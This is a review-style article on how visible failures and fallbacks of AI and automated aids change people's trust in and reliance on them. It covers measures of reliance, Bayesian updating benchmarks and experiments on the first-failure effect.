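# How one visible fallback or failure changes people's reliance on AI systems

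## What counts as a fallback and how reliance is measured

People who use automated systems to diagnose patients, drive cars or answer questions decide case by case how much to rely on them, and what the system did last time affects that decision. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined how people's trust in automation and their use of it change with experience, including experience of failure. Fallbacks have received less attention. In a fallback, a system detects that it has reached a limit and switches to a safer mode, for instance by handing the task to a person, withholding an answer or using a weaker model. A failure or a fallback can lead the user to rely on the system less, more or just differently.

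Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested such a fallback with clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. Their tool gave each patient separate scores from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). All three conditions commonly cause respiratory failure, and a patient may have several of them at once or none. For 134 of the 259 clinicians, the tool sometimes replaced a score with the message "the model defers to you". If the COPD score is missing, the doctor clearly has to judge COPD without the tool's help, but it is less clear what she should make of the two remaining scores or of the tool's answer on the next patient.

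A clinician could infer that a tool which withholds predictions where it is weak deserves more confidence when it does give one, or that a tool which can't give a prediction for a common lung disease is probably unreliable on the others. The first inference was correct in this experiment because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to make the tool withhold every wrong prediction, so every score still shown correctly indicated whether the patient had the condition. The clinicians could not know this. They had only ticked a box confirming that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

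### Four kinds of event

A user of such a tool can encounter four outcomes. The system can give a correct output, or it can give a wrong output without warning, which is an undetected error. It can also fall back. A fallback is warranted if the system would have got the case wrong or should not have handled it, and unnecessary if the system could have handled it correctly and safely.

"Undetected" here means that the system did not catch the error, though the user may notice it at once. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) made a simulated self-driving car swerve into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, an error that a driver can see without a warning. A wrong pneumonia score, however, can go unnoticed for days or permanently.

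Warranted and unnecessary fallbacks are much harder to tell apart. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately withheld some correct predictions too, since any real mechanism for spotting errors is unlikely to be perfect. These unnecessary fallbacks made up about 11% of the withheld predictions, and their messages looked exactly like the others. Learning the outcome does not help much either. If later tests confirm COPD, the doctor learns whether her own judgement was right, but not what the tool would have answered. Similarly, a driver who obeys a takeover request, an automated car's signal to resume control, never finds out whether the car would have managed. The outcome can reveal an undetected error because the system's answer is on record, but after a fallback the user has to guess whether it was warranted from how hard the case looked and how often the messages come.

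Most experiments showed people wrong outputs, and far fewer showed them safe fallbacks. A result about one kind of event may not hold for the other.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief about how well the system will perform, while reliance is behavior, such as accepting an output or leaving the system in control. The two are easy to confuse because we would expect people to use what they trust.

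People's reported trust and reliance are only loosely related to how much they actually rely on a system. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found a low average correlation between the two across people. When experimenters raised a system's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use did. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions with an AI aid, and trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's ratings of their reliance and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, which is stronger but still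 leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

People's reliance on an aid can also change while their trust ratings stay the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people whether images made of blue and orange squares contained more blue or more orange. An automated aid then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct for half of the participants and got worse at the same rate for the rest. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups or change over time. The rate of switching to the aid's answer rose in the first group and fell in the second. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

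Participants might switch more often with a more reliable aid without forming a new opinion of it, a possibility Holland and colleagues did not test. An aid that is always right contradicts participants only when they have made a mistake, and people tend to make mistakes on the images they feel least sure about. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many answers that were correct and confident.

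Trust and reliance also differ for more ordinary reasons. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) lists workload, time limits, the effort of engaging, perceived risk and self-confidence as other influences on reliance. A doctor with forty scans to read before midnight may accept the output of a tool she has a low opinion of. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because of the social barriers to approaching an expert. A rating taken after a failure therefore measures what people now think of the system, but only weakly predicts what they will do with its next answer.

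### Reliance that fits the case

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on whether the output deserved it. The usual scheme crosses the two:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, if the user's own answer is worse |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A fallback does not fit in any cell of this table because it gives the user nothing to accept or reject. To measure its effect, researchers have to look at later outputs and at how well the person handled the case the system returned to them.

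The table also leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. Küper and colleagues recorded a dermatologist's first answer, the AI's advice and the dermatologist's final answer for 5,352 decisions. The advice was wrong in 1,115 of them, and the final answer was also wrong in 625 of those, an over-reliance rate of 56% by the table's definition. But in 543 of the 625, the dermatologist's first answer was already wrong. Of the 569 cases where a dermatologist started out right and then received wrong advice, only 82 (14%) ended with a wrong answer.

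Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise the more basic objection that decisions are scored by hindsight. If an aid is right in eight of every ten disagreements with its user, and nothing in the cases marks the two where it is wrong, the user's best policy is to accept its advice in all ten. Under the table's scoring, those two still count as over-reliance.

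Guo and colleagues define reliance as a probability instead:

γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

Here a is the final decision, y^AI is the AI's recommendation, and y^H is the person's own judgment. The measure excludes cases where the AI and the person agree, because it is impossible to tell whom the person followed. Someone over-relies on the AI if their γ is higher than that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

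They then split the shortfall in a person's results into two parts. Let R be the best expected score anyone could reach with the information at hand, R^m the best score possible for someone who accepts the AI's answer as often as this person does, and B the score the person gets. R − R^m is the reliance loss, which is what the person loses by accepting too often or too rarely. R^m − B is the discrimination loss, which is what the person loses by accepting in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the most that combining human and AI could add over always following the better of the two, which puts different experiments on one scale. A failure can change either loss, by making a person accept the AI's answers less often or by teaching the person which ones to doubt.

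### The usual measures

Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers aloud, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?", eight times per drive, and drivers answered on a scale from 1 to 7. A single question can track trust closely through a failure, but it is imprecise and doesn't show why someone chose a score. Longer questionnaires cover more but interrupt the task. Their wording can also make a belief look like a behavior. For example, the six-question survey in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) includes "I can depend on the AI", which measures whether people believe they can depend on the AI, not whether they do.

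The switching rate comes closest to Guo and colleagues' definition. A person answers first, sees the AI's answer, and may revise. The researcher counts how often the person switches when the two answers differ. Agreement alone is weaker evidence of reliance, because a person may agree with the AI without relying on it. *Why not both?* (2023) compared trials with and without a switch. Reliance scores were 33.11% higher on the switching trials, while trust scores were only 5.51% higher.

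Many researchers now measure switching separately depending on whether the person or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started out right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. Either measure is misleading without the other. The dermatologists scored 86% on self-reliance but 10% on AI reliance, so the high self-reliance score reflects that they kept their own answer nearly every time and isn't evidence of vigilance.

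For answers on a scale there is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves divided by the distance to the advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a dermatologist first puts the chance of malignancy at 40%, sees the aid's estimate of 80% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

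All of these measures require people to record an answer before they see the AI's advice, then give a final answer afterward. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. People seldom follow it in everyday work, and Holland and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer first may itself change how people see the advice.

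Bets and delegation choices avoid the problem. In a bet, the person stakes money on the system's next answer, so she can lose money if her opinion of it is wrong, though a cautious person may bet little on a system she rates highly. In a delegation choice, the person decides beforehand whether she or the system will handle the next case. This measures her general estimate of the system, but not whether she can spot its bad answers. Automated driving involves a natural form of this choice, because the driver can take the wheel at any time. In a study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers took over an average of 1.32 times per drive in good conditions and 3.32 times in heavy rain, when the car swerved slightly and half their pay was apparently at stake.

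Reliance can also be measured by how much people check the system's work. The same drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and could watch videos while the car drove. They looked at the video 42% of the time in the easy drive and 27% in the risky one. Gaze does not prove attention, but measuring checking can detect changes that the other measures miss. If someone used to accept 95 of every 100 outputs without reading them, and now reads all 100 and still accepts 95, her oversight (the monitoring and correcting of the system's work) has increased greatly while her acceptance rate has stayed the same.

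### When a fall in reliance is an improvement

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic aid answer the same yes-or-no question about each case. When their initial answers differ, exactly one of them is right. Out of every 100 such disagreements, the aid is right in 70 and the doctor in 30. One day the aid visibly misses a tumour. The invented counts below cover only these disagreements and show how the doctor behaves before the failure and two ways she might behave afterwards.

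| | Before the failure | After: she re-examines the scan before accepting | After: she is warier of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts when the aid is right (of 70) | 66 | 63 | 50 |
| Accepts when the aid is wrong (of 30) | 27 | 9 | 22 |
| All acceptances (of 100) | 93 | 72 | 72 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 69 | 84 | 58 |

Reliance drops from 93% to 72% whether she re-examines the scans or only grows warier. If she re-examines them, over-reliance falls from 27 cases to 9, under-reliance rises from 4 to 7, and she gets 15 more cases right. If she only grows warier, she rejects 20 good answers along with 8 bad ones and gets 11 fewer cases right. Guo and colleagues' γ is 0.72 in both columns, so the whole gap between 84 and 58 correct cases is discrimination loss.

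A combined score can mislead in the other direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants did not become measurably better at telling good advice from bad. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

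Real experiments also have far fewer disagreements to count than the invented doctor does. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists each judged 24 lesions and had about nine disagreements with the aid per person. Dividing those nine by whether they came before or after a failure, and again by whether the aid was right, would leave very few per person in each category. Researchers therefore pool many people, but a group average can hide the difference between those who became more discerning and those who began ignoring the aid.

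## How far one outcome moves a user's estimate of a system

How far a single failure should lower a user's estimate of a system depends on how much evidence the user already had. One mistake should barely change the estimate of someone who has watched a diagnostic aid handle a thousand cases, but it should lower the estimate much more for someone who first used the aid this morning. The Beta-Bernoulli rule, a standard result in probability theory, calculates the size of the change, and researchers use it as a benchmark for how people actually revise their estimates.

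### The Beta-Bernoulli rule

The rule assumes that the system has one fixed chance of being right on each case, and that the user doesn't know it. The user starts with a best guess at that chance, the prior mean, and with a number S, which is how many past cases the guess is worth. After some further successes and failures, the new estimate is

posterior mean = (S × prior mean + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

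A user with a prior mean of 0.90 and S = 10 reasons as if she had already seen nine successes and one failure. One more failure makes it nine successes in eleven cases, and her estimate falls to 0.82. She then needs nine successes in a row to get back to 0.90. If S = 100, the same failure leaves her with 90 successes in 101 cases, or 0.89. She still needs nine successes in a row to recover, because one failure and nine successes average 0.90 regardless of how many cases came before.

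A success would have raised the first user's estimate only from 0.90 to 0.91, so the failure moved it about nine times as far. In general, a failure moves an estimate m / (1 − m) times as far as a success does, where m is the current estimate. That ratio is 9 at 0.90, 4 at 0.80 and 1 at 0.50. People who think well of a system should therefore lose more trust from a failure than they gain from a success, even if they are unbiased.

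The rule doesn't determine what S should be. Two people who see the same mistake can both be reasoning correctly even if one changes their estimate by one point and the other by eight, because they are reasoning from different histories.

### Why a fallback is not a failure

Suppose a system would get 85 of 100 cases right if it answered them all. Instead, it falls back in 15 cases, 10 that it would have got wrong and 5 that it would have got right. It gets 80 of the other 85 right, so its accuracy on the cases it answers is 94%, up from 85%.

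A user who scores each fallback as a failure counts 80 successes in 100 and concludes that the system is worse than one that never falls back. If her estimate started at 0.85 with S = 20, it falls to 0.81 under the rule. If she had counted only the answers, it would have risen to 0.92.

She has confused how often the system answers with how often its answers are right. The first matters for planning the work, since somebody has to handle the 15 cases it returns, and the second for deciding whether to accept its next answer. A fallback lowers the answer rate but doesn't count as a wrong answer.

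A fallback may even be a reason for a user to raise her estimate of how often the system's answers are right. In this example, a system that fell back at random would still be right on 85% of the cases it answered. Accuracy on answered cases rises above that if more than 15% of the fallbacks are warranted, and two thirds of them are. The user can't observe that share, though, so she has to guess how much credit to give. A fallback can also be a sign that the system handles the current kind of case badly, and then some extra doubt about its next answer on a similar case is reasonable.

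The experiments that compare people with the rule have used right and wrong answers, with no fallbacks, so they measure how strongly people react to actual failures.

### How far people's estimates move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 adults in the United States work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten cases each. They fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of the 7,200 trials, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next case right.

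To calculate S for each person, the researchers asked before each task what the person would believe about the AI if its next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. Someone who starts at 80 and expects to move to 82 after a correct answer and 72 after an incorrect one is treating the 80 as if it were based on nine cases.

Participants' reports moved in the right direction, but on average by only 0.52 of the step the rule prescribed. Other ways of handling incoherent answers to the hypothetical questions gave 0.47 to 0.49. A failure that should have lowered a participant's estimate of the AI by eight points therefore lowered it by about four. The benchmark is based on each person's own S, so participants reacted about half as strongly as their own predictions implied. They under-reacted to evidence in general, which is unexpected given the literature on algorithm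 aversion, in which people abandon a good algorithm after seeing it err.

Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When a participant's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next task was 3.0 points higher on average, or 4.3 points in a simpler model that doesn't adjust for people's differing baselines. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no further difference. So if a few failures on a grammar task lower someone's estimate by eight points, her first estimate for travel planning might be two or three points lower.

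Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over between tasks as irrational. The assistant was the same throughout, so a person who doesn't know how its abilities vary has some reason to take its record on one task as evidence about another. The inference misled people in this study because the researchers had set each task's accuracy separately.

### Most reports do not move at all

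Few individual belief reports moved by about half the prescribed step, although that was the average. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reports were unchanged from the one before. About another 9% had changed by less than five points. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the rule, the slope was 0.494 across all the reports that they could compare with it and 0.949 among those that moved.

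The reanalysis shows that the average of one half combines many reports that did not change with a minority that changed a lot. When a report did change, a failure left it about 19 points lower than a success would have from the same starting belief. The higher figure does not show that the people who changed their reports were near-perfect Bayesians, because the reanalysis selected those reports for having changed, and excluding unchanged reports tends to raise the slope however people update their beliefs.

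People were more likely to change their rating of the AI after a surprising outcome. Someone who rates the AI at 90 is much more surprised by a failure than by a success, and in the reanalysis, her estimated odds of changing that rating are about three times as high after a failure as after a success.

A person who reports the same number twice may still have changed her belief. In the earlier example with S = 100, the correct response to a failure was a drop from 90 to 89, and anyone who thinks in round numbers would reasonably leave the slider at 90. Participants each had to give 30 such reports, and some may have stopped bothering to adjust the slider. A bet on the AI's next answer would have given them more reason to report small changes.

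Still, rounding doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. People who never changed a report within any task saw outcomes that were, on average, just as surprising as those everyone else saw. Yet by the end of a task their reported estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 for people who had changed a report at least once. Participants also didn't divide cleanly into learners and non-learners. The researchers fitted 13 possible patterns of updating to each person's ten reports in a task. "No update" was the best fit in all three tasks for 17.5% of participants and in none for 52.1%. For the rest, it was the best fit in one or two tasks.

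### Recent outcomes count for more

The Beta-Bernoulli rule gives the same estimate whether a failure came yesterday or fifty cases ago, but people don't seem to update their estimates this way. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared eight models of learning on data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. The students saw whether the aid was right each time, then estimated its chance of being right on the next ship. In most groups, the aid's reliability changed partway through without warning.

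Of the students whose data clearly favoured one model, the Beta-Bernoulli rule was the best fit for between 0 and 9%, depending on the group. The model that did best overall has two learners running side by side. Each corrects its estimate r by a fraction α of the latest surprise:

new r = old r + α × (outcome − old r)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slow learner has a small α and the fast learner has a large α. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two estimates differ by too much, which is a sign that the system may have changed. In that case, the person reports the fast estimate.

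In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow learner and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average gap that triggers the switch was 0.31. Suppose both learners start at 0.90. One failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.87 and the fast one to 0.59. The gap is just under 0.31, so the person reports 0.87. A second failure straight afterwards widens the gap to 0.47, and the report drops to 0.38. One success then narrows the gap enough for the report to return to 0.85. These figures use group averages, and with a slightly lower threshold the sharp drop would have come after the first failure. The example still shows how a person can barely react to one mistake, overreact to the next and recover almost at once. The Beta-Bernoulli rule also allows a small reaction to the first mistake, but a second mistake straight afterwards then has to move the estimate even less.

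Giving recent outcomes more weight makes sense if a system's reliability can change, as it did for most of these students and does whenever a company updates its software. It would be a mistake if the system's reliability stays the same. Users often can't tell whether it has changed.

### The same error can cost different amounts of trust

The models so far account only for whether the system was right. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked whether the person's own result also matters. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested them on 40 pairs, each with one picture from the series and one new one. For each pair, participants chose the picture they remembered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%,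 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

| The aid was | First choice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Users' estimate of the aid fell 5.0 points when they abandoned a right answer to follow its wrong recommendation, and 3.7 points when they ignored the recommendation (p = .01). The aid made the same error in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result rather than its quality.

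Participants may have been responding reasonably rather than showing outcome bias. They chose when to ignore the aid, and presumably did so when they already suspected it was wrong. An error they expected should lower their estimate of the aid less than a surprising one. The experiment can't separate this explanation from outcome bias because it didn't randomly assign people to follow or ignore the aid.

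The change in trust also depended on whether people had first answered correctly on their own, though the evidence is uneven. When the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points among people who had first been wrong and by 1.2 among those who had first been right, a clear difference. When both the aid and the final answer were wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points among people who had first been right and by 4.2 among those who had first been wrong, but this difference was only marginal (p = .07).

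Trust fell roughly three times as much after a failure as it rose after a success. Yang and colleagues call this pattern negativity bias and list it among the basic properties of trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) builds it into a version of the Beta rule that weights successes and failures separately. But even under the plain rule, if someone thinks an aid is right 80% of the time, a failure lowers that estimate four times as much as a success raises it. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but a threefold difference isn't evidence that people overreact to failures.

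### Learning what a confidence score is worth

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. A user who sees a wrong answer can then judge the score as well as the system, and an error given with high confidence should reduce trust more than one given with low confidence.

Li and Steyvers (2026) isolated this kind of learning in *Learning to Trust*. On each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four groups of participants, but its confidence scores differed. One group saw scores that were too high, one saw scores that were too low, one saw reversed scores, where high confidence meant a probable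 error, and one saw undistorted scores.

People learned quickly with the overconfident and underconfident AIs. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. People given reversed scores had a much harder time. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them were still at or below 60% over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

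Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person translates the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every level of confidence, and w is how much attention the person pays to the score. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to the surprise, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus v. The change in w is also multiplied by log(c / (1 − c)), which is positive when c is above 50% and negative when it is below.

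The average participant started with b, their overall trust in the AI, at about 0.60 and w, their trust in its confidence scores, at about 0.69. That person would give an AI that states 90% confidence an 89% chance of being right. If it turns out wrong, the surprise is large and both b and w fall. If the AI states only 20% confidence, the person gives it a 41% chance. An error then lowers b by less than half as much, assuming the same learning rate, and raises w because the low score was a good warning.

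A low score on a wrong answer is the closest thing in these experiments to a warranted fallback. This result suggests that a system could gain from exposing its weak spots, since users would learn to take its high scores more seriously. But Li and Steyvers's participants found out immediately that the doubtful answer was wrong, which a user can't do after a fallback.

By the end, the group with the overconfident AI had learned to heavily discount a stated confidence of 60%. In the fitted model, they read it as about a one-in-three chance of being right, though they read a stated 80% as about 88%. Their baseline trust had moved faster after errors than after successes (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). With the underconfident AI, the pattern reversed (0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes). People evidently learned more from whichever outcome exposed the flaw in the AI's confidence scores,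 rather than applying a fixed penalty to failure.

### From the estimate to the next decision

A lower estimate of an AI matters for oversight only if it changes what the person does. In the three-task experiment, Biswas and colleagues found that participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they felt confident in themselves. Their view of the AI had a somewhat stronger effect than their self-confidence. When the researchers considered both together, the odds of delegating were about 17% lower with a ten-point fall in the estimate of the AI and about 14% lower with a ten-point rise in self-confidence.

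Someone who delegates 70% of the time and lowers her estimate by four points after a failure, the average response in the earlier example, would then delegate about 68% of the time, a change too small to notice. If she is one of the minority whose reported estimates change, and hers falls by 19 points, her delegation rate would drop to about 62%. This calculation assumes that people's estimates affect how often they delegate, which the experiment didn't test, but it suggests that one ordinary error changes most people's next decision very little.

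In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied whether such changes lead to better or worse decisions. They gave laypeople 30 science questions each and doctors 30 diagnostic cases each. For each one, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, revised their own answer if they wished, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the participant did on the next case where the participant and the AI disagreed.

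Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. On these figures, a failure that moves a doctor from high trust to low would lead her to accept fewer of the AI's wrong diagnoses but reject more of its correct ones.

Across the levels of trust, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. Patton and Wickens found only a weak link between trust and reliance across people, but the difference is probably due to the method. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individuals. With pooling, the low-trust decisions also come partly from people who distrusted the AI from the start, and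 only 20 doctors took part in this comparison. The figures therefore don't measure how much a given doctor changes after a failure.

The later experiments assigned people to conditions at random, so they give better evidence that these mistakes are avoidable. When a participant's trust fell below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer, and under-reliance in those moments dropped by 13 to 31%. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong, and over-reliance dropped by 10 to 23%. Showing supporting explanations all the time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. For the science questions, a forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but when trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect.

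All of this depended on participants reporting their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from the record of the interaction, including who had been right and when, but could not reliably identify when it was low or high.

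## Whether the first failure matters more than later ones

The updating rules that researchers use as benchmarks give a person's first failure no special status. Many human-factors researchers suspect that the first failure does matter more, and they call this the first-failure effect. The name covers two claims. One is that people handle the first failure badly because they don't expect it. The other is that trust and reliance drop further after the first failure than after later ones. Either effect can occur without the other. A driver absorbed in a video may react late when her car first leaves its lane, yet still trust the car an hour later. A doctor may catch a tool's first mistake at once and never rely on the tool again.

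### Where the claim comes from

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had participants do 30-minute sessions of simulated flight tasks while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation failed once per session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. When participants had other tasks to do by hand, only about half caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early. This is good evidence that people miss rare failures, but it can't show that they handle a first failure worse than a second, because each session had only one.

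The claim about trust comes from a literature review by Wickens and Xu (2002), *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention HMI 02-03*. They argued that a run of successes raises expectations, so the first failure reduces trust and reliance more sharply than later failures do. They also thought the size of the effect would depend largely on what people had been told about the system beforehand.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007) is often cited alongside these two. In it, 18 people matched friendly units to enemy targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time, and the researchers measured the speed and accuracy of their decisions. With the 80% aid, errors reduced accuracy more when the aid had recommended a decision than when it had only organised the information. That fits the idea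 that people handle failures worse when they have stopped expecting them. But even the 80% aid failed repeatedly, and the study mainly compared types of aid and error rates, not the first failure a person encountered with later ones.

### Errors placed early, late or throughout

The most detailed test of timing is *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), a dissertation later published as a journal article (Sanchez, Rogers, Fisk and Rovira, 2014). Participants drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. A warning system alerted them when a deer was in the way, and they pressed a key to steer around it. They could check the warning by holding down the spacebar to see the view outside, but while they held it they could not do their other task, keeping a drifting square inside a box. Sanchez counted each check as a failure to rely on the system.

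The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each, and the system was right on 95.4% of them. It made ten errors of one type, either false alarms or misses, and then a single error of the opposite type. Participants lost one acre of land whether they obeyed a false alarm or overlooked a deer the system had missed. Depending on the group, the ten errors fell in the first half of the hour, in the second half or throughout. Sixty adults aged 18 to 24 and sixty aged 65 to 75 took part, ten in each combination of age, error type and timing.

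People who experienced false alarms checked more often when the alarm was on, and those who experienced misses checked more often when it was off. Since the alarm was off for about three quarters of the hour, misses led to more checking overall. Misses also lowered trust more than false alarms did, although *Type of automation failure*, an earlier thesis from the same university, found the opposite.

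Timing affected trust and checking differently. Trust was lowest when the errors came in the second half of the hour, while participants checked more when errors came throughout the hour than when they all came in the first half. Timing also had a much larger effect on trust (effect size .30) than on checking (.07). The mismatch may be partly because participants rated their trust only once, at the end. By then, those with early errors had seen half an hour of faultless work, while those with late errors had just seen a string of failures. Sanchez therefore reads the result mainly as a recency effect, but also allows that half an hour of perfect performance had raised expectations, an explanation that a single rating at the end can't separate from recency.

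Older adults trusted the system more than younger adults did, except when the errors came late. They checked alarms more often and took longer to adapt to the type of error. They also rated the system as less reliable when errors came late, while timing hardly affected younger adults' ratings. Older adults don't always react more strongly, though. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, younger adults lowered their trust more when the car failed.

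The single error of the opposite type is the best evidence in this experiment for the claim about handling. Only 17 of 140 people (12%) caught it, including another 20 participants with farming experience, compared with 54% for the other errors. People who had learned to doubt the alarm had stopped looking outside when it was silent, so they hit the deer it missed. Tiredness could also be a cause because this error always came last, though in one of the three timing conditions it came after only 28 minutes.

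### What people did straight after the first error

Sanchez also tested the claim about reliance directly, by counting how many people checked the outside view just before and just after each error. If the first error mattered more, checking should have jumped after it and changed less after a later one, such as the sixth. Checking did not clearly jump after errors in general, but the counts for the first error were more suggestive. The table shows the change in the number of younger adults who checked, out of ten in each group.

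| State of the alarm and type of error | Errors in the second half | Errors in the first half | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on, false-alarm group | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Alarm on, misses group | +5 | −1 | 0 |
| Alarm off, false-alarm group | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm off, misses group | +1 | −4 | +1 |

Checking rose in all four rows only among people who had first seen 30 minutes of perfect performance. Sanchez calls this partial evidence for a first-failure effect, which seems about right or even slightly generous. With ten people per group, two or three account for most of the entries. Most participants also began the hour by checking nearly everything. If nine people out of ten are already looking outside, an early error can add only one more. After half an hour without errors, many had stopped looking, so checking could rise more in the late group.

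These errors were also only the first of the session, and participants already knew that the system made errors. During training, every participant had watched it miss one deer and raise one false alarm, and had heard that it was "very reliable, but not perfect". If Wickens and Xu are right that instructions matter, this should have weakened any first-failure effect before the hour began.

### Faults in a simulated plant

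Lee and Moray (1992) tracked people's trust from trial to trial as they ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with an automatic pump. According to Sanchez's summary, trust fell when the pump failed and recovered quickly once it worked again. A failure after a reliable period lowered trust significantly, while an equally large failure that came after other failures had little effect. When the pump failed on every trial for a long stretch, trust eventually began to rise.

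Revised estimates of accuracy don't easily explain the rise, because under the Beta-Bernoulli rule every failure lowers the estimate, though by a smaller amount each time. Sanchez suggests that people got used to a faulty system. They may also have learned to work around a fault that had become predictable, in which case their ratings partly measured how well they were coping.

The plant results support the idea that a failure damages trust more after a good run, but they don't show that the first failure is special. If so, the fifth failure could do as much damage as the first if enough faultless trials came before it. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials. A rating taken straight after a failure would then miss part of its effect, and a second failure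 soon afterwards would occur while trust was still changing because of the first.

In a later study of the plant, Lee and Moray (1994) found that most people used the automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted their own ability to run the plant by hand. Reliance might therefore collapse after one particular failure even if every failure lowers trust by the same amount. Suppose an operator rates her trust in the controller at 8 and her own skill at 5, and each failure lowers her trust by two points. She keeps using the controller after the first failure, when her trust is 6, but switches it off after the second, when her trust is 4. If she had rated her own skill at 7, she would have switched it off after the first. A researcher who recorded only whether she used the controller would see reliance collapse after the second failure in one case and after the first in the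 other.

### Explanations that need no special first failure

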